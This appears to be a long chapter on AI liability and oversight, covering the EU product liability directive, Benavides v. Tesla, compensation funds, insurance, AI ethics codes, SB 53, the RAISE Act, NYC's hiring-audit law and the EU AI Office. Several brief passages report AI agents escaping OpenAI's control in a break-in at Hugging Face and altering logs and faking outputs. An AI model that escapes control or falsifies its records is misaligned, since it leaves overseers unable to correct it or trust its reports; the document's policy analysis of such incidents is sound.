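### Disclosure and the five presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing, and they can require the firm to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the man sues only the adapting firm, he has to rely on other law to get the hospital's logs.

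The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but the court must presume a defect or a causal link in five situations. The firm can rebut each presumption.

| Situation | What the court presumes | How it could arise in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The firm withholds its tests on patients with slow pulses |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The tool fails a safety requirement in medical-device law |
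| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The tool puts every patient in the lowest category for an hour |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The tool overlooks sepsis, and the patient's sepsis gets worse |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain the ranking, but the tool misses four times as many patients like him as nurses do |

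The presumption based on safety rules will become more useful once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. A system without the logging the Act requires would then be presumed defective, so a firm could no longer gain by keeping poor records.

The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The preamble names machine learning as a source of complexity, and says that a claimant need not explain how the system works or why its workings make causation hard to show. But the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", which is meant to be a lower standard than the usual one in countries that require a high probability. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so judges might disagree about whether a 40 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have helped is enough.

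### Defences and several defendants

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they marketed the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A firm that runs its triage tool from its own servers therefore can't use the defence if a later update caused the defect.

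The firm may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This "development risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the firm knew. If a published study had already shown that heart medicines mislead such tools, not knowing about the study would be no excuse. If no such knowledge existed, the man could lose even after proving a defect, so the directive leaves some of the hardest cases from the responsibility-gap debate without compensation. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and Finland does, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

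If the model was a defective component, the man could sue both its developer and the firm that adapted it, and each would be liable for the full amount. If the developer is outside the EU, he could sue its importer or authorised representative. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the firm owes him, although his own fault could. A claim against the hospital would normally have to be for negligence, without the directive's presumptions.

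### How far the member states have got

Claimants rely on the national laws that put a directive into effect, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, and seven at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

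Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, but there was still no government bill on 4 December.

The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, judges must interpret the existing law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. A claimant may also be able to sue the state for failing to implement the directive, but this is a poor substitute for suing the company.

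National laws adopted on time may also differ. Countries may make their rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. But Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face, and courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a developer or deployer had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

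In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The two reasons are compatible, since governments and companies that wanted fewer rules had little reason to agree on new ones.

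The product liability directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. So Derek Mobley could not use the directive against a recruitment platform, nor could Jake Moffatt use it to recover an air fare. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive makes a firm that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries, but not for financial loss alone.

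Hugging Face could not claim under the product liability directive for the break-in either, because it is a company. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with agents have sharpened the debate over who is liable for harm during testing, before any product reaches the market. In a parliamentary debate in October, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that would cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, as Stanciuc reports. But while the AI Act can lead to fines, it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. People whose losses fall outside the directive can still claim under national law, but they usually have to prove both fault and causation without help.

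### Dividing the bill when one party is insolvent

Suppose a victim proves damages of 10 million, and the court assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 50 per cent to the deployer and 20 per cent to a professional user. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing. The amounts the other two pay depend on the rule the court applies.

| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | User bears | Victim's unpaid loss |
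|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 5 million | 3 million | 2 million | 5 million |
| Joint and several liability, with the victim claiming from the developer | 10 million | 8 million | 2 million | None |
| Pro rata reallocation | 10 million | 6 million | 4 million | None |

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim loses the deployer's 5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all 10 million from the developer, which then recovers the user's 2 million and is left paying 8 million. If she collects from the user instead, the user recovers 3 million from the developer and is left paying 7 million. Pro rata reallocation keeps the final split from depending on whom she collects from. It divides the missing 5 million in the ratio of the remaining shares, 30 to 20, so the developer pays another 3 million and the user another 2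 million.

Somebody has to bear the loss when the deployer is insolvent, and the victim had no say in who deployed the system. The developer may have chosen the deployer as a customer and could have required it to carry insurance. Joint and several liability gives developers a reason to require insurance, although they may respond by refusing to sell to small hospitals and start-ups. A developer can still fairly complain about paying 8 million for 30 per cent of the responsibility. Pro rata reallocation seems the fairest of the three approaches when both remaining parties can pay.

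The EU directive entitles the victim to full payment from any firm liable under it, and leaves the division among firms to national law. A contract cannot limit what a firm owes the victim, though a manufacturer may agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses.

### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon led to a real division of this kind. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Benavides was standing beside. The crash also badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

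In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026.

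McGee's share was about $86.4 million, far more than most drivers could pay, and he had settled with the claimants separately. Without the punitive damages, the claimants would probably not have received most of that money. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla. More than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay is punitive damages, which are rare in Europe, so the total is a poor guide to what a European court would award.

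The case shows that a jury can hold a driver mainly responsible without excusing the company that designed the system he was misusing. The exact percentage matters because each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million in damages.

### Paying when nobody can prove fault

Some victims will fail to prove a defect, and some who succeed will find that nobody can pay. The EU directive allows but does not require countries to compensate people through a special scheme, preferably one funded without public money, when no firm is liable or the liable firms are insolvent. Hilbert suggests three American models for compensating people harmed by AI, and compulsory insurance is another possibility.

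| Model | Who pays | Remaining incentive to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted sites | Owners, operators and firms that sent or carried the waste, with a public fund as a backstop | Strong, because one firm may have to pay for everything |
| Vaccine injuries | Buyers, through a tax on each dose | Weak, because safer vaccines pay the same tax |
| Nuclear accidents | The operator's insurer, then all operators together | Moderate, because operators pay for one another's accidents up to a limit |
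| Compulsory insurance | The insured firm, through its premiums | Depends on whether the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones |

Under Superfund, the law on polluted sites, a contributor can usually be held liable for the whole clean-up unless it shows that the damage can be divided. This is harsher than Hilbert's description, in which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Under the harsher rule, the man in the triage case could claim his full damages from any one of the data supplier, the developer or the adapting firm, and leave them to argue about shares. He would still have to show that the tool harmed him. Superfund also pays for cleaning up land, not for people's injuries, so it is more a model for allocating costs than a ready-made compensation scheme.

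Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose a milder version, in which the law presumes every party is liable unless that party proves it owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability for partial duties. For instance, a data supplier that noticed a shortage of patients on heart medicines might be liable for not reporting it, but not for failing to fix the tool. Partial liability fits AI supply chains well, because it rewards a firm for passing on what it knows. Custers and colleagues accept that their proposal could discourage innovation, and small suppliers would have to spend money proving that they were not responsible.

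The vaccine programme goes furthest in separating payment from blame. It presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time after vaccination. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The man with sepsis would probably do better under such a scheme than in court. But it would be hard to list the injuries typical of AI, because a stomach bleed looks the same whether or not a chatbot recommended the ibuprofen.

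A flat levy also weakens companies' incentive to take care. Suppose two companies each provide 500 million health answers a year. The careful company's answers cause 50 injuries and the careless company's cause 150, and each injury costs $500,000. A fund needs $100 million to cover them, so a levy of 10 cents an answer costs each company $50 million. The careless company could prevent 100 of its injuries by spending $30 million on better safeguards. But this would halve the levy for both companies, saving the careless one only $25 million, so it doesn't buy them. If each company paid for the injuries it caused, the same safeguards would save the careless company $50 million, and it would buy them. A levy that rises with the number of injuries a company causes would work much better, but the fund would have to trace injuries to companies, which the scheme was partly meant to avoid.

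Congress created the no-fault compensation programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market and officials feared shortages. That reasoning could apply to a triage tool that reduces mistakes overall but harms a few patients nobody could have identified beforehand, though it is much less persuasive for a chatbot built to keep people talking.

Insurance pools like the nuclear industry's suit rare disasters. Each American reactor operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives them a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island they founded an institute that inspects their plants. The leading AI developers are few enough to form a similar pool to cover attacks by runaway agents. However, the nuclear scheme caps what the industry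 pays, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress. The EU directive forbids such caps on what a firm owes an injured person, so a European pool could only supplement the firms' liability.

### Whether insurers cover AI losses

Compulsory insurance would make sure someone could pay, as it does for cars. Insurers could also reward care by charging less to firms that keep good logs or pass an outside test. To do this they would have to measure the risk, which is hard because AI systems change quickly and have a short record of claims. Liability insurance pays only when the firm is liable, so on its own it would not help the man if he could not prove a defect. It would have to come with strict liability, a presumption or a policy that pays victims directly.

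Some insurers are excluding AI risks while others are covering them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. Munich Re, however, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from failing AI tools through a company called Armilla. Many older policies do not mention AI, so a firm may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim. Reed Smith advises companies to check their exclusions against the new EU directive, which exposes them to claims over software and lost data.

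Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at once. One hospital's bad decision produces one set of claims, but a fault in a widely used model could harm patients in a thousand hospitals on the same day. If governments made insurance compulsory while insurers were excluding such losses, firms that could not find cover would have to stop operating. That might be a good result for a dangerous agent with no containment, but for an ordinary triage tool, governments would probably have to require only modest cover at first and spread the largest losses through an industry pool.

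## Turning ethical principles into enforceable duties

Insurers can reward a firm for passing an outside test, and European courts will presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule. Both need a rule specific enough that they can tell whether a firm has broken it, but most ethical principles that companies and governments have published for AI, such as "AI should be fair", are too vague for that.

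Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply to a company that uses software to choose interviewees. The software picks 120 of the men (20 per cent) and 60 of the women (15 per cent). A rejected woman complains that men were a third more likely to get an interview. The company replies that 240 of the men and 120 of the women had the required qualifications, and that the software picked half of the qualified people in each group. A trade union objects that the requirements include ten years of unbroken employment, which rules out many mothers. All three are using a reasonable meaning of fairness. If the company's ethics charter promises only to be fair, an inspector would have to invent a rule for what counts as fair before she could decide whether the company had broken that promise.

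### What 84 guidelines agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, most of them issued after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, though 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice or fairness.

The guidelines agreed on the word "fairness" more than on its meaning. In some, it meant preventing bias, and in others it meant diversity, a right to appeal, access to the technology or its effect on jobs. Companies wrote about fairness and bias much more often than about discrimination, the term with the clearest legal consequences. The proposed remedies ranged from technical standards to new rights of redress, and data protection offices especially favored audits. Some demands also conflicted. For example, making a system less biased may require more data about more people, while protecting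 privacy may require letting them withhold it.

Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on who should enforce ethical principles for AI. Thirteen of the documents they reviewed did not specify whom they were for, so no particular person or organization can break their rules.

### From a principle to a duty

To make fairness enforceable, a legislator first has to choose one definition of it. Suppose a city decides that hiring software is fair if it selects men and women at similar rates. This is a political choice, and a company subject to the rule could reasonably complain that the definition ignores qualifications. The city then has to settle six practical questions.

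| Question | The city's answer | What could happen without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants | The employer and the software supplier each leave the testing to the other |
| By when? | Before first use, then every 12 months | The employer is always about to start |
| How do they measure it? | Divide the lower selection rate by the higher one | The employer chooses a measure that it passes |
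| What record must they keep? | The number of applicants and selections in each group, and the software version, for three years | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
| Who checks? | An auditor whom the city assigns, with access to the software and the data | The employer marks its own work |
| What follows from a bad result? | If the ratio is below 0.8, the employer must justify its criteria within 30 days or stop using the software, with a fine for each day's delay | The employer publishes the bad result and carries on |

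The company's ratio is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75, so it has 30 days to justify its criteria. It can probably defend a requirement for an engineering degree, but it will have more trouble explaining why the ten years of employment must be unbroken. People can still disagree about fairness under this rule, but the company must give its reasons to somebody who can reject them.

The threshold of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use to identify hiring practices to examine more closely. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a company with a ratio of 0.81 may discriminate and one with 0.79 may have good criteria. The duty therefore requires a justification before anything is banned.

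### Why AI companies cannot simply copy medicine

The drafters of AI principles had a respectable model. Medical ethics also relies on a few broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy, and doctors take them seriously. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this works because of four things that AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
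- **A professional history.** Medicine has revised its norms over centuries, often after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Codes for software engineers are short and offer little specific advice.
- **Proven ways to apply principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed policies and precedents from earlier cases. Researchers have proposed methods for building values into software, but have tested them mostly in universities.
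- **Sanctions.** A doctor who behaves badly enough can lose her licence. A software engineer whose professional association expels him can usually go to work the next morning.

The first difference is one of degree, since hospitals also have budgets and targets. The managers in the triage case showed this when they dropped the doctor's check. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation prevents hospitals from putting money first. That makes the fourth difference the most important, and it is also the one legislators can do most about. He suggests they start by licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

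An experiment supports his doubts about codes that nobody enforces. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short dilemmas about software. They told about half the participants that the imaginary employer followed the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and showed them the code. They told the others only that the employer had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions.

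One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Of the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 of 49 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and both groups had heard that their employer cared about ethics. It therefore shows only that adding a code to a general appeal to ethics has no large effect. In several earlier experiments in other fields, however, people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. According to a review of many studies cited by Mittelstadt, codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

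The students' knowledge of the scandal seemed to matter more than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned it was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. Students who follow the news may be more careful to begin with. But the story of the scandal, unlike the code, also includes a consequence for cheating, since the company paid $30 billion.

### Ethics washing, and what soft law is good for

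Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies publish ethical principles mainly to look responsible and delay regulation. Mittelstadt finds the accusation hard to dismiss, because signing a vague code costs a company nothing, improves its reputation and gives politicians a reason not to legislate. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now agree that focusing on high-level principles has been insufficient at best.

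Soft law has defenders too. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) points out that principles give developers a common vocabulary for discussing ethical problems. An engineer worried about a triage tool can raise "fairness" at a meeting without first persuading her colleagues that it is a proper subject for engineers. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods before a legislature mandates one.

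The strongest evidence for soft law is the history of the safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it will test its most capable models for extreme dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Some developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish one. California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in 2025, and New York followed. Legislators could build on an existing practice, and companies that had already published a framework could hardly object that doing so was impossible.

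A pledge can delay one law and later help prepare another, so this history doesn't refute the charge of ethics washing. Legislators can do very little with a promise to respect human dignity. A pledge is more likely to be useful later if it commits the company to something an outsider can check, such as a published framework that can be compared with what the company did.

### How far companies kept their promises

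In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

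The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a stolen model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.)

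A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it had promised to protect its weights, not to describe publicly how it did so. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. But five companies published something about how they protect their weights, so the others could probably have done the same without revealing much. Without such disclosure, the public can't distinguish a company that guards its models well from one that signed the pledge and did nothing.

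Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither received full scores. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum where firms can share information, although it was unclear whether they shared anything about risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

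All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies seem to have kept the promises that also helped them sell their products. The study can't show how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior, because nobody recorded what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it.

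The frameworks that companies published after Seoul have similar weaknesses. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52 per cent. Most of the twelve didn't clearly specify what level of capability would make the company pause development. The scores measure how good the promises were, not whether companies kept them, and a weak framework is easier to comply with.

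### When a broken pledge is a deceptive statement

Consumer protection law can make a voluntary promise enforceable if a company uses it to win customers and the promise is false. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law, under which a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Commission to stop misleading users about their privacy. The Commission later accused the company of breaking that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

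States and cities have similar laws. New York City's law covers deceptive practices in the sale of consumer goods and services, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. The city's consumer department can demand documents and ask a court for an injunction, civil penalties and repayment to customers. California relies on a similar idea in alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its testing.

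This route works only for promises specific enough to be proved false. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague, but a regulator with access to the company's records could disprove "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." A promise made to the president at a ceremony is harder to enforce this way than the same words on a subscription page, because consumers may never have heard it. A company could also argue that a false statement about the security of its model's weights didn't affect consumers' decisions, since few people choose a chatbot for that reason.

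Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that publishes detailed safety procedures risks a lawsuit whenever it departs from them, and it can avoid that risk by publishing nothing. The obvious remedy is to require companies to publish these procedures.

### Laws that require a safety framework

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both turn ethical principles into enforceable duties for developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose models. The main figures for New York come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

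| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
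| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 uses both methods of making a pledge binding. A large developer must write a framework and comply with it, and must not make false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also cover dangers from models that the company uses only internally, whereas the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to systems on the market.

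The developer still sets most of its own standard. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but it doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop. A company could therefore comply by promising modest precautions and taking them. Supporters can fairly reply that the framework is at least public, so experts can criticise a weak one and a court can compare it with the company's conduct, but this only works if somebody checks.

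The definitions also exclude many harms, because both laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither law helps the man whom the triage tool sent home. In both states, an ordinary loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet that test, because the agents escaped OpenAI's control but killed and injured nobody. California also includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents altered logs and faked outputs, which might qualify. The company could argue that the risk was not catastrophic, or that the behaviour fell under the law's exception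 for tests designed to bring it out.

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and victims cannot get them through public records requests. In Bovens's terms, the developer answers to a state office that can question it, but the public cannot see the answers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe a security flaw that others could use, but it makes the quality of the state office more important. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the state attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

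States could make up for small offices by sharing what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. This would most help states that have no reporting law of their own. Illinois has passed a third frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

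### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress could still override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). New York nevertheless opened its register for developers in November.

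Companies that want a single federal rule argue that they can't train a different model for each state. This is a good argument against fifty conflicting safety standards, but it is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company can publish one framework and send similar reports to both states. If Congress preempted these laws without replacing them, frameworks would become voluntary again, and enforcement would depend largely on deception law.

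### A duty that employers could avoid

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that even a specific duty can fail. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and applicants have received notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor calculates the ratios between the selection rates of different sex, racial and ethnic groups. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

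For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

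The study doesn't show that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, sends its notices by email, or has concluded that the law does not apply to its tool. It may also have hidden an unfavourable audit or never heard of the law. All of these cases look the same from the outside. Eighteen reports would be an excellent result if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but a terrible one if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the firms that comply but cannot identify those that don't.

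The problem comes from the city's definition of a covered tool, which includes only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the software's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition.

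Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives its score a weight of 40 per cent, experience 35 per cent and references 25 per cent, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 35 per cent and experience 40 per cent, so it doesn't. The software could disadvantage the same applicants at both companies. An employer could avoid the law's requirements by changing two numbers in an internal document that applicants will not see. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which may count as a success.

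Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result does not breach it, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing failure to publish would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The published audits are consistent with employers withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is not proof, because the employers with the fairest tools may also have been the most willing to commission an audit.

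An applicant may learn little even from a published audit. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission. They may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically defensible because a ratio based on three people means very little, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed a fifth of all the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

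The study has limitations. It took place a few months after enforcement began, and the sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. However, a later official audit suggests that the problems continued beyond the first months of enforcement.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to its telephone hotline never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's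 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Enforcement failed for two separate reasons. Employers that published no audit escaped because nobody could tell whether the law covered them. The 32 companies had published their audits, but the department didn't read them properly, which was all it needed to do. Better training might fix the second problem, and the department has promised it, along with better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale reports that the city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new research division.

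To fix the first problem, the city would have to change the duty. It could require every employer above a certain size to file a short annual statement on whether it uses software to score applicants, which product it uses and how much weight it gives the score. An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, whatever its reason, and a false statement would be a separate violation. The RAISE Act comes closer to this design, because a large developer must register if it passes fixed thresholds for computing power and revenue. Outsiders can verify revenue fairly easily. Computing power is harder to verify, but it does not change when a manager rewrites the hiring criteria.

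## Investigating and punishing violations

New York City's consumer department had a specific rule to enforce and could check published audits, but it missed most of the potential problems in them. A law changes what firms do only if someone has the staff, access and legal power to act on violations. A regulator has to learn that something may be wrong, get information from the firm, test the system, order a correction, impose a fine and collect it, and a case can fail at any of these steps.

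The European Union's AI Office is the main example of an enforcement body for the most powerful models. It is part of the European Commission and has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). These models can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Their providers have had to follow the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

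| Step | What the AI Office can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of a violation | Receive incident reports, complaints and tips | The firm reports late and nobody else knows |
| Demand information | Set questions and a deadline | Vague or incomplete answers |
| Test the model | Demand access, up to the level of the firm's own staff | Too few qualified testers |
| Order a correction | Request changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn | People have already downloaded copies |
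| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No proof of intent or negligence, or a court cancels the fine |
| Collect | Enforce the fine through courts in EU countries | The firm has no assets there |

### Learning of a possible violation

Providers of the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents without undue delay. The regulator therefore often depends on the firm for its first notice. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but Benifei's complaint would still be fair if the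 notice came after the post.

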